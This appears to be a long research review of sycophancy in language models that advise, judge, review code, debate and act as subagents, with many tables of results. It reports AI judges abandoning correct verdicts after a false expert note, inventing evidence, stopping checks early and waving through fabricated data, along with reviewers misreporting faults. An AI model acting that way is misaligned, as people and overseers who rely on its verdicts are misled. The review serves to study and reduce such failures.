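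Two results suggest that the models were not simply weighing evidence sensibly. The statement "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is right, yet it moved the models at least half as much as the professor's statement did. Some of the apparent deference therefore comes just from naming an option, which could also explain some of the deference to wishes. The models, including base models, also moved more when a user insisted on an answer than when a professor calmly stated it. This may be because people who insist tend to get their way in the texts the models learned from.

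The results were different when the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every version with further training gave them up more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. On the questions where they were least sure, the released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers.

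Preference training isn't the only cause of giving in. In the Tülu 3 lineage, models gave in most often right after training on example conversations, and preference training reduced this. In the OLMo 2 lineage, they gave in more after each stage. Even before anyone rates their answers, models may learn this behaviour from the example conversations, in which assistants presumably apologise and correct themselves a lot.

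In the private-grader test, Shapira and colleagues placed the user's claim in the same message as the question, which tests a kind of deference that base models already show. The test did not measure the habit of backing down under an objection, which is more likely to come from training on conversations. Hiding the audience might not have removed that habit either, for the reason given above, but the test cannot show what causes it.

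The results also cast doubt on a prediction from the human studies that an advisor will defend an answer it has committed to. When users said "I think the answer is B" along with the question, the trained models that Yao and colleagues tested switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When users said it after the model had answered, the figure was 61% to 100%. Of the two small models that Shapira and colleagues studied, Llama gave way more often after answering than before (85% against 57%), and Qwen less often (38% against 51%). A consulting agent that asks for a blind diagnosis first therefore has another reason to save that answer and reveal its own theory in a fresh conversation.

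### Phrasing

An agent can reduce the pressure it exerts by changing how it writes. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, varied the form of users' messages and found that models were much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. Sycophancy also rose steadily with the certainty a user expressed and was stronger when the user wrote in the first person. Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

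The coding agent could therefore replace "I'm certain it's the cache" with "Could the cache be the cause?" "What is causing the crashes?" would be safer still, because even a neutral mention of an option has some effect.

Bhalla and Gligorić also found more sycophancy toward firmer claims, and Seo and colleagues found that users who said they were not very sure were the least persuasive. An AI agent's certainty deserves little of this extra weight, because models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

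The phrasing with the largest effect in that study was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" With a wrong answer in place of X, average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%, while attributing the same answer to an expert lowered it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues warn that the wording may turn the question into a request to continue a story in which the model has already chosen an answer. Even if that explains the drop, it would still be a concern for a developer whose agents share a project and write "we" in their messages to each other.

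### Conversation history

Most of these experiments use a single short prompt, but an advisor may receive the record of several hours' work. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, averaging 90 requests each. They gave five models this history along with requests for advice on personal conflicts, and compared the answers with those the models gave without any history.

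Conversation history usually made the models more agreeable, but the size of the effect depended on the form of the history. A *memory profile*, a short summary of what the system has learned about the user, increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, full conversations increased agreement by 25%, but profiles had no significant effect. Neither form had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

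Artificial conversations not drawn from any user also raised agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini. Some of the effect must therefore come from having any long conversation in the context, rather than from knowledge of a particular person. An executor's record of its work might affect an advisor similarly, though the experiment used personal questions with no correct answer.

Jain and colleagues also had participants judge whether explanations of political topics reflected their own views. For the two models tested, the explanations leaned further toward a participant's views only when the model could infer those views from the history. Removing an agent's explicit conclusions from a handoff may therefore not be enough to prevent accommodation. If the record shows twelve attempts to repair the cache, an advisor can easily infer that the agent thinks the cache is at fault.

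### When the claim or the question comes from an AI

Models distinguish between human and artificial sources. Among the outside sources Seo and colleagues tried, "ChatGPT said that the answer is X" raised accuracy the least when the answer was right, and lowered it less than some other sources did when the answer was wrong. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models answers that supposedly came from friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed the experts more than they followed other language models, even when the experts were wrong.

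The preference for human experts can reverse when models are shown how well each source performs. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models had to bet on one of the two, several older models, including GPT-3.5 and two Claude 3 models, were more likely to choose a strong algorithm than an equally strong human. A consulting agent that quotes its past success rate might therefore get more deference than one that only identifies itself as an AI.

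These experiments label the source of a claim, but the model still answers an ordinary user who passes on what an AI has said. No published experiment seems to have told a model that the asker is an AI agent and compared its response with its response to the same message from a person. Such a test would be simple to run, since only the stated sender would have to change. Adding a wish or an objection without reasons to some of the messages would help distinguish accommodating the sender out of habit from weighing evidence.

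Nobody has run this experiment yet, but much of the pressure would probably persist when the user is an agent. Deference to claims in a prompt appears before any training on ratings and doesn't depend on whether the user will see the answer. An agent's request also usually reaches the advisor in the position where a person's message would go, so a habit of backing down learned from conversations with people could carry over. The label "AI agent" might weaken the effect, since models defer less to claims credited to ChatGPT, but Seo and colleagues found that even those claims moved the models.

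There is much less evidence on requests to review the agent's own work. Zeroing the weights behind factual deference had no consistent effect on how much Llama and Qwen praised users' arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Overpraise may have a different cause, perhaps one closer to seeking approval, so an advisor that resists the agent's theory about the crash could still overpraise the agent's patch for it.

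## Experiments on agents that review or debate other agents' answers

In most experiments on sycophancy, a model has only its own knowledge to weigh against the opinion in the prompt. An advisor that reviews another agent's work can often check the result directly by running the program, querying the database or opening the files. If advisors give way mainly because they lack information, this ability should make them much more independent.

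### A false note to judges with tools

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this on AI judges, models that decide whether another agent has completed a task. Each judge received the full record of the agent's work, tools for inspecting the outcome, and an instruction to investigate before deciding. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each assessed an agent's work on about 980 tasks from five datasets covering software repairs, command-line work, file organisation, databases and web research. Automatic checks determined the correct verdict for each task.

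Each judge assessed a task three times without an outside opinion, and the majority result became its blind verdict. It then assessed the task three more times with a sentence added to its instructions stating that an expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the verdict. The expert's supposed verdict was always the opposite of the judge's blind verdict, so it was correct only when the judge had been wrong.

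| Judge | Blind accuracy | Harmful flips (share of correct verdicts) | Helpful flips (share of wrong verdicts) | Accuracy after harmful flips only | Accuracy after all flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

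In summary, Brown and colleagues put the harm at up to 40% of correct verdicts. The table pools the five datasets, and the rates for each pair of judge and dataset ranged from 3% to 77%. The highest rate is based on only 47 database tasks.

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note was false, so a judge's accuracy without the note is a poor predictor of how well it will hold its position. Sonnet 4.6 appeared to hold its position much better, but it had produced the work in the software-repair and command-line datasets and may have been reluctant to reject its own output. On the other three datasets, 21% of its correct verdicts flipped, compared with 40% for Opus.

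All four judges switched more often when the note was true than when it was false. Their own findings may explain the difference, but the judges were probably also less sure of their wrong verdicts, which would have made any contrary opinion more likely to sway them. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that judge code. Hints about authority and other irrelevant features raised accuracy when they pointed to the right answer and sharply lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one.

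Deferring to an expert is sometimes right. Suppose a judge knows that 75% of its blind verdicts are right, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of its verdict. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, disagrees. The disagreement multiplies the odds against the verdict by 4, making them 4 to 3, so the judge should switch.

In many of these tasks, however, the judge had much better evidence than its average record. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the work with 99% confidence. If that confidence was justified, the judge should have changed its mind only if the expert was at least 99 times as likely to give its verdict after a failed copy as after a successful one. With the note, the judge again found all 200 records, but it failed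 the work and wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

When the extra sentence came from somebody who claimed no expertise and admitted to only skimming the work, 8% of correct verdicts flipped, compared with 26% for the expert's note. Some of the 8% may be due to chance, since a judge that reached a verdict by two votes to one could reach the opposite verdict on a second attempt.

### Over-trust, fabrication and under-investigation

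Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.7) compare the judges' blind and informed runs and sort the harmful flips by cause. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the judges under study. One cause was *over-trust*, in which the judge states the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note, as in the customer records case.

In *fabrication*, which the paper calls hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement. One agent had sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that every file was in the right place, then decided that the agent had worked in a backup directory and that the real check would look elsewhere. The judge's own commands had shown that the agent's directory was the right one.

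In *under-investigation*, the judge stops investigating at the first sign that the note is correct. One agent had to analyse a company database with about 240,000 current salaries but instead built a table of 12 invented employees. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real data and scored the work 25 out of 100. With a note that praised the work, the judge stopped after 11 calls and scored it 95. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up the data but called this a minor concern.

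Over-trust accounted for 67% of harmful flips by Sonnet and 75% by Opus (which the paper calls Opus 4.6 in this part of the analysis). The other two judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three causes. As a check, three people independently sorted 97 flips and by majority attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to fabrication. The models agreed with the human majority on 74% of these flips. Their main error was labeling too many flips as fabrication (26 instead of 9), so the finding about over-trust is fairly secure.

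The tax professionals in Cloyd and Spilker's study made their mistakes mostly while searching for evidence, whereas the Claude judges usually made theirs after finding the right evidence. A consulting agent could catch many of the judges' errors by reading their findings as well as their verdicts. For example, a finding that all 200 records are present does not fit a verdict of failure.

Other cases leave more room for interpretation. One agent identified a Chinese fiddle in a museum as a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, a kind of huqin. The judge found the same facts with and without the note, but accepted the answer only without it.

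Telling a judge to investigate harder may not help. The two Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the other two judges flipped less often in longer runs. This suggests that the Claude judges' flips weren't simply due to too little investigation. It doesn't prove that investigation makes Claude more deferential, because hard tasks take more steps and a judge whose findings contradict an expert has a reason to keep checking.

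### What made the note persuasive

In a further experiment, Sonnet 4.6 examined 138 failed attempts and marked which of seven or nine types of error each one contained. Brown and colleagues then added a note that listed every type as present and measured what share of the unmarked types Sonnet now marked. For example, if it marked two of nine types without the note and six with it, it added four of the remaining seven, or 57%.

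| Supposed source of the note | Share of remaining error types that the judge added |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 79.8% |
| Reviewer | 68.5% |
| No source named | 61.9% |
| Automated checker | 53.5% |
| Earlier AI judge | 38.1% |

A note attributed to an earlier AI judge had about half the effect of one attributed to a human expert, and less effect than an unattributed note. This fits Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models follow human experts more than other models. It is also some of the best evidence that an advisor would give an AI agent's view less weight than a person's, but still a good deal. However, the experiment used only one judge, and the note's wording differed slightly between sources. The supposed AI judge was also a third party, whereas a consulting agent is usually defending its own work.

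The other results resemble what Dubois and colleagues found for users' messages. The judge added 62% of the remaining types after reading a note that the errors were definite, and 22% after reading one that they were possible. Asking the judge to check for the errors had much less effect (22% to 24%) than asserting that they were there (46% to 65%). The same note had the most effect in the judge's instructions (77%), somewhat less in a message after the record (66%) and the least inside the record (34% to 43%), even when it appeared there 25 times. An agent's theory may therefore sway an advisor less when it appears within a long record than when it is part of the request.

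On four of the five datasets, judges were easier to talk into failing good work than into passing bad work. On the web research tasks, for example, a false note flipped 53% of correct pass verdicts but only 14% of correct fail verdicts. The rate for fail verdicts is often more relevant, because consulting agents usually claim that their work is finished. Software repair was the exception, with 21% of correct pass verdicts and 36% of correct fail verdicts flipping, so a judge may be quite easy to convince when a coding agent insists that its patch works.

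### Attempts to make judges more independent

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6:

- *Guard instruction:* one line warns the judge that any earlier review may be unreliable and tells it to reach its own conclusion.
- *Evidence checklist:* the judge must work out the task's requirements and cite something it observed for each one.
- *Learned guidance:* the judge receives a short guide to good judging, drawn from its own past runs.
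- *Second check:* a further pass without tools overturns a verdict of failure that cites no specific fault.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% |
| Learned guidance | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Second check | 16% | 29% |

The guard instruction worked best and needed almost no extra resources, but it also removed most of the helpful flips. Brown and colleagues stress that it cut helpful flips by 18 percentage points and harmful ones by 13. Relative to their starting rates, however, harmful flips fell by more (72%, against 60% for helpful flips). Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the notes are right. The figures are optimistic because Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note the guard instruction and the learned guidance were meant to counter.

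Some of the lost helpful flips matter little. Across the four judges, 29% of helpful flips came from blind trust in a note that happened to be true, and another 38% came from a new reading of evidence the judge already had. In the remaining third, the note prompted a decisive new check. For example, one judge couldn't open a web page it needed to verify a list of films. Without the note, it assumed the list was right, but with the note it retrieved an archived copy of the page and found that one of the films wasn't on it.

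The evidence checklist had little effect, probably because a judge that relies too much on the expert already has the evidence it needs. None of the remedies used the equivalent of a forensic laboratory's blind verification, which would mean recording the judge's verdict before showing it the note. The experiment's control runs did this, so the method is practical, but it requires at least one extra run.

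### Reviewers that reject correct work

Other studies found that reviewers were too critical rather than too agreeable. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. The prompts included no opinion of the code. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one set when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. In nearly half of their explanations for wrongly rejecting a program, the five models claimed a logic error, often without giving an example that would make the program fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement they had made up.

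Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and found that many of the "correct" programs were faulty. The original checking code had never run the tests for one of the three benchmarks. The table shows how many supposedly correct programs the models rejected under different conditions.

| Models and programs | Yes or no only | Explain and fix |
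|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, programs that passed stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after a check of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include programs in Java. Asking for an explanation and a fix still makes reviewers stricter, but good reviewers now rarely reject short programs that really are correct. The final row may slightly favour the reviewers, since Farrag looked for hidden faults mainly in programs the models had rejected. In 29 of the 39 cases where this search confirmed a new fault, a reviewer had already named it, so a developer who dismissed the objection as overcorrection would have missed a real bug.

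Some current models still reject correct work. Farrag cites a test by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs. Farrag also let a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra execute the Python programs it was reviewing. The agent accepted no faulty programs but rejected 18% of those that had passed the stronger tests. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own version and tested only that, so it never checked whether the original had the fault it reported. The agent under-investigated even though there was no outside opinion to influence it.

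False rejections make up a larger share of all rejections when most of the code is correct. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, Farrag's corrected rates imply that about a third of the programs rejected under the longer prompt would be correct. The suggested repairs can then do harm. When reviewers rejected programs that no later check had shown to be faulty, 29% of their repairs failed the tests or did not run.

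Evidence that code works can also fail to change a reviewer's verdict. Farrag describes a study by Zhan and colleagues (2026) in which telling two AI judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their verdicts. In Farrag's own experiment, showing reviewers the results of running the requirement's examples lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points, and by an insignificant 0.4 points after the check of disputed programs. Guo and colleagues (2026), whom Farrag also cites, found that official test results helped more. Five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches when they saw these results instead of unchecked evidence.

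One possible reason judges would follow an expert's verdict but ignore a report of passing tests is that the verdict settles the question the judge has to answer, whereas a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Good news may also have less influence than bad news, as it did in most of the datasets Brown and colleagues used. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right, but together they show that models don't accommodate every favourable claim about another agent's work.

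### Review by a different model

Developers often ask a model from one company to review code by a model from another, hoping it will notice different mistakes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

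| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's work a great deal, while GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse, most likely because Claude was better at these problems, whichever model it was reviewing. Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of Claude's ten faulty drafts. If a model from a different family noticed different mistakes, GPT-5.5 should have repaired more of them than Claude did. Ten drafts are too few to rule out some benefit from mixing families, but the measurements of correlated errors by Gorbett and colleagues also suggest that any benefit is small.

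The same figures allow a rough comparison of blind and informed answers. Claude solved 106 problems on its own and 104 when it started from GPT-5.5's drafts, so the many faulty drafts hardly misled it. GPT-5.5 solved 83 on its own and 96 when it started from Claude's drafts, but it would have solved 106 by approving every draft.

Because GPT-5.5 was reviewing a more accurate model, its rewrites did more harm than good. A consulting agent can limit this harm by treating the review as a list of objections to test instead of accepting the revised program. On these problems, Claude working alone was slightly more accurate than Claude reviewing a GPT-5.5 draft, and it cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44.

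### Debate among models

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, often for several rounds. Each model acts as both consulting agent and advisor. Researchers hope the models will reject bad arguments, but the models may also converge because each gives way to the others.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran five-round debates among two or three copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. The questions came from MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The models debated either without a judge or with a Qwen model that read the debate and chose one of their answers. The baseline was the better of the participating models answering once.

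| Team | MMLU Pro: single model | Debate | Debate with judge | CommonsenseQA: single model | Debate | Debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 72.8% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

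Debate between two models did not improve accuracy on MMLU Pro and lowered it on CommonsenseQA. Adding a third model or a judge helped, mostly on MMLU Pro, the harder test. Only some debates, all without a judge, were less accurate than single models, though the paper's abstract describes sycophancy as having this effect on debates in general.

Yao, Shang and colleagues also measured the *disagreement collapse rate*. It covers debates in which the models first disagree and at least one is right. The rate is the share of these debates that do not end with all the models agreeing on the right answer or, if there is a judge, with the judge choosing it. For two Llama models on CommonsenseQA without a judge, it was 86%. One model started with the right answer in each of these debates, but both ended with it in only 14%. If the pair had always settled on one of their two answers by coin toss, the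 rate would have been about 50%. However, the measure counts an unresolved disagreement as a collapse, so not all of the 86% is false consensus.

To test whether sycophancy was the cause, the researchers had GPT-5-mini score how far each debater echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. On CommonsenseQA, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with how often a debater abandoned a right answer. The correlation is less informative than it looks because the researchers told GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match the others, so a debater that drops a right answer for another's wrong one will score highly almost by definition.

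A more direct test varied how agreeable the debaters were. Prompts assigned each debater a position on an eight-point scale from "troublemaker", which values independent reasoning, to "peacemaker", which puts harmony above accuracy. Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst. Many of the best pairs combined a more independent debater with a more agreeable one, though Qwen and Llama did best on CommonsenseQA when both debaters were troublemakers.

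The effects of personality were small. Two Qwen models scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA across 45 combinations of personality, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of 45 results. Changing the judge's personality made almost no difference. Telling one advisor to be difficult is therefore unlikely to improve a panel much.

### Discussion compared with separate answers

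The gains from three-model debates in that study may have come from having three answers to choose from rather than from the discussion. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote among models that never see one another's answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) made this comparison with teams of ten copies of the same small model. In one condition, the copies read one another's reasoning for two rounds and revised their answers. In another, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others' work. Both teams then voted. The questions were hard problems in mathematics (GSM-Hard) and in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting (MMLU-Hard).

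| Model and test | Single answer | Discussion, then vote | Separate revision, then vote | Agreement after discussion | Agreement after separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
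| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Discussion did worse than separate revision in every row, although the differences for Llama weren't significant. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that developers use to measure and charge for a model's work. Most of the extra tokens came from reading the other copies' reasoning.

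Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard are a clear case of false consensus. After discussion, an average of 90% of the copies agreed on an answer and the team was right 61% of the time, compared with 82% agreement and 67% accuracy after separate revision. A consulting agent that took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the less accurate team more. After discussion, at least one of the ten copies gave the right answer on 74% of the questions, so the vote discarded a right answer on about 13% of all questions.

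This conformity appeared even when each Qwen copy saw few other answers. On MMLU-Hard, a copy gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time when it saw the answers of nine others, and 77.2% of the time when it saw only two. These figures include cases in which a copy was right to adopt the common answer. The copies saw the most confident answers first, which may have made them more likely to conform.

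Another control suggests that the content of the discussion added little. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave some copies reasoning about unrelated problems to read instead. On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 63.2% with this unrelated reasoning and 58.8% with reasoning about the problem it was solving. The unrelated examples may have contained useful methods, but a copy couldn't have learned from them which answer its peers preferred.

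Whether an exchange improves the average answer depends on how many models are right to begin with. Let a be the share that are right, R the rate at which wrong models switch to the right answer after an exchange, and V the rate at which right models switch to a wrong one. The share that are right grows only if

(1 − a)R > aV, or equivalently a < R / (R + V).

For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, R was 18.9% and V was 12.9%, which puts the threshold at 59%. A single Qwen model was already right 57% of the time, so discussion could improve accuracy very little, even though wrong copies switched more readily than right ones. For Llama, R was 15.8% and V was 21.4%, which puts the threshold at 42%, below its starting accuracy of 46%. On GSM-Hard, Qwen started at 26% and had a threshold of 73%, leaving plenty of room to improve, but its copies improved at least as much when each revised its answer alone. The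 calculation is rough because it treats R and V as constant from round to round.

Ministral failed on GSM-Hard for a different reason. Its copies abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading the others' reasoning, but they adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and agreement fell. The extra text seems to have confused them instead of persuading them, so harmful flips are not always a sign of accommodation. The token limit may be part of the cause. Answers on GSM-Hard were limited to 350 tokens, and Bertalanič and Fortuna had to raise the limit on MMLU-Hard because Ministral often failed to produce an answer in the right format.

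These results come from small models with no assigned roles, and current advisors are far more capable. But Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a 2025 study by Wynn and colleagues in which debate sometimes lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Brown and colleagues cite *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova and colleagues, 2026) for evidence that sycophancy can spread from one agent to another.

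Discussion is most likely to beat separate answers when one participant knows or can check something that the others can't. Suppose one advisor blames the database for hourly crashes and another blames the cache. If they exchange only their verdicts, each has a reason to give way but no new way to tell who is right. If one of them has logs showing that open database connections reach their limit just before every crash, sharing those logs gives the other a good reason to change its mind.

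## Delegation experiments and the quality of subagents' answers

When one agent hands a task to another, it also decides which logs, notes and opinions the other will see. Delegation experiments vary what the subagent sees and check its answers against known solutions. Most study subagents rather than advisors, but an advisor depends in the same way on what the other agent shows it.

### Fresh, full and curated handoffs

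In a *fresh* handoff, the subagent receives the task and the raw material but none of the orchestrator's conclusions. In a *full* handoff, it receives the orchestrator's entire context, including abandoned theories. In a *curated* handoff, someone selects the parts of that context the subagent needs.

Commercial tools offer the first two as settings. *Agent Architecture*, from the agent-software company LangChain, describes an "isolated" subagent, the default, which gets only a task description, and a "fork", which gets the supervising agent's whole state. Anthropic's Claude Code now lets the main agent start forks on its own initiative unless the user turns this off.

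A fresh subagent in these products still reads a message that the orchestrator wrote. As the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) puts it, "Fresh is not the same as independent". For example, the message "find the bug in the cache" passes on the orchestrator's theory about where the bug is, even though the subagent sees none of the orchestrator's history.

A subagent can give a worse answer than the orchestrator would have got alone for several reasons. In the example of the crashing web service, they would look like this:

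- *Deference:* The subagent has logs that point to the database, but the orchestrator says that the cache is at fault, and the subagent agrees. Deleting the orchestrator's opinion would correct the answer.
- *Missing information:* The orchestrator has already switched the cache off for an hour, and the service crashed anyway. It doesn't mention this, so the subagent suspects the cache too. Deleting the orchestrator's opinion would not help, but adding the test result would.
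- *Distorted question:* The orchestrator asks which setting makes the cache keep entries too long. The subagent finds the setting, which is a correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the crashes. Passing on the user's original request would help.

Deference is a form of accommodation pressure and lowers accuracy, but other things that aren't accommodation pressure lower it too. A drop in accuracy after delegation therefore doesn't show that the subagent deferred to anyone.

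### The danger band

In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) ruled out missing information by giving the subagent everything it needed to answer each question. One question lists spending on groceries ($40 and $30) and dining ($50, $25 and $40) and asks which category is highest. The answer is dining, which totals $115, compared with $70 for groceries.

In the scenario, the orchestrator has followed the list as it grew. After the first dining purchase, groceries were still ahead, so an early note calls groceries the highest category. A later note correctly puts dining in the lead. The three handoffs differ only in which notes the subagent sees:

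- Fresh: the list of purchases alone.
- Curated: the list and the correct note.
- Full: the list, the correct note and between 1 and 32 copies of the outdated note.

The subagents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The questions involved either adding up amounts or finding the most frequent item.

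| Model size (parameters) | Fresh | Curated | Full, with 32 outdated copies | Chose the outdated answer after the full handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 83% | 53% | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% | 51% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Average of these four | 71.5% | 94.8% | 73.7% | 25% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

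With the full handoff, the 1.7B model did 19 percentage points worse than with a fresh start, while the three larger models did 13 to 20 points better. The smallest model showed no net change. Hu and Ramachandran call the range of ability in which inheritance does net harm a "danger band".

The name makes the smallest model, at 0.6B, sound safer than it was. The correct note added about 30 points, but the outdated copies removed them. For the 1.7B model, the correct note added 31 points and the outdated copies removed 50. The full and curated handoffs differ only in the outdated copies, so the gap between their scores measures how much an outdated opinion influences a subagent. For the next two sizes, the gaps were 3 and 2 points.

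A test on 40 of the scenarios ruled out length and repetition as explanations for the 1.7B model's loss. The model scored 33 points higher than after a fresh start when neutral text of the same length replaced the outdated copies, and 36 points higher when 32 copies of the correct note replaced them. The loss must therefore have come from the content of the outdated note.

Question difficulty alone doesn't explain why the larger models resisted. Hu and Ramachandran adjusted the difficulty of the counting questions until the 1.7B and 4B models both answered about 86% of them correctly after a fresh start. The full handoff lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy by 9 points and raised the 4B model's by 14.

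### When the subagent sees only one view

The larger models' resistance depended on also having the correct note. In another test, Hu and Ramachandran removed that note, leaving the facts and 32 copies of the outdated conclusion.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after a fresh start | Accuracy with only the outdated note | Chose the outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55% | 22% | 69% |
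| 1.7 billion | 64% | 1% | 97% |
| 4 billion | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 84% | 6% | 94% |

All four models now mostly followed the outdated note, although the facts beside it were enough to show it was wrong. The larger models apparently compared the notes with the facts and with each other when they had both notes, but they rarely redid the calculation when they had only one.

Most consultations resemble this second test. An advisor usually reads some evidence and one opinion, the consulting agent's. Even an executor's complete record may contain only one view if the executor settled on the cache early and never wrote down another theory.

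Some of this deference could be reasonable. A model that answers 84% of such questions correctly by itself should follow notes that are right 95% of the time. But a subagent that repeats the note in 94% of cases gives the orchestrator almost no new information.

The experiment doesn't establish that a consulting agent would benefit from putting a rival theory next to its own, because the second note was always correct. A poor rival theory might only give the advisor another wrong answer to choose.

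### How far these results extend

The models were small, and today's advisors are far more capable and can reason before answering. Reasoning did not help the 1.7B model, which lost 17 points with it and 15 without, but Hu and Ramachandran did not report the same test for larger models.

Thirty-two copies is also a lot. With one outdated copy beside the correct note, the 1.7B model still did 24 points better than after a fresh start, and the full handoff became worse than a fresh start only at eight copies. The test without the correct note always used 32 copies, so it doesn't show what effect a single unopposed opinion would have.

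The order of the notes also mattered. The 1.7B model lost 15 points when the outdated copies came last but gained 14 when they came first. An executor that has just adopted a wrong theory may therefore mislead a weak advisor more than one that adopted the theory early and later dropped it.

Hu and Ramachandran also had the models write the notes themselves. A model playing the orchestrator calculated running totals from an incomplete list, corrected them after seeing the rest, and passed both notes to a copy of itself. Including the outdated totals once lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy by 17 points compared with a fresh start. In a separate version, briefly mentioning the old conclusion without any totals did no net harm to any model. A mistaken analysis with figures may be more persuasive than a bare assertion, although the 1.7B model produced the intended error and correction in only half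 of the 60 scenarios.

On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two existing sets of questions that require finding facts in several passages, the full handoff never did significant net harm. Curated handoffs still beat full ones, by 10 points on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA.

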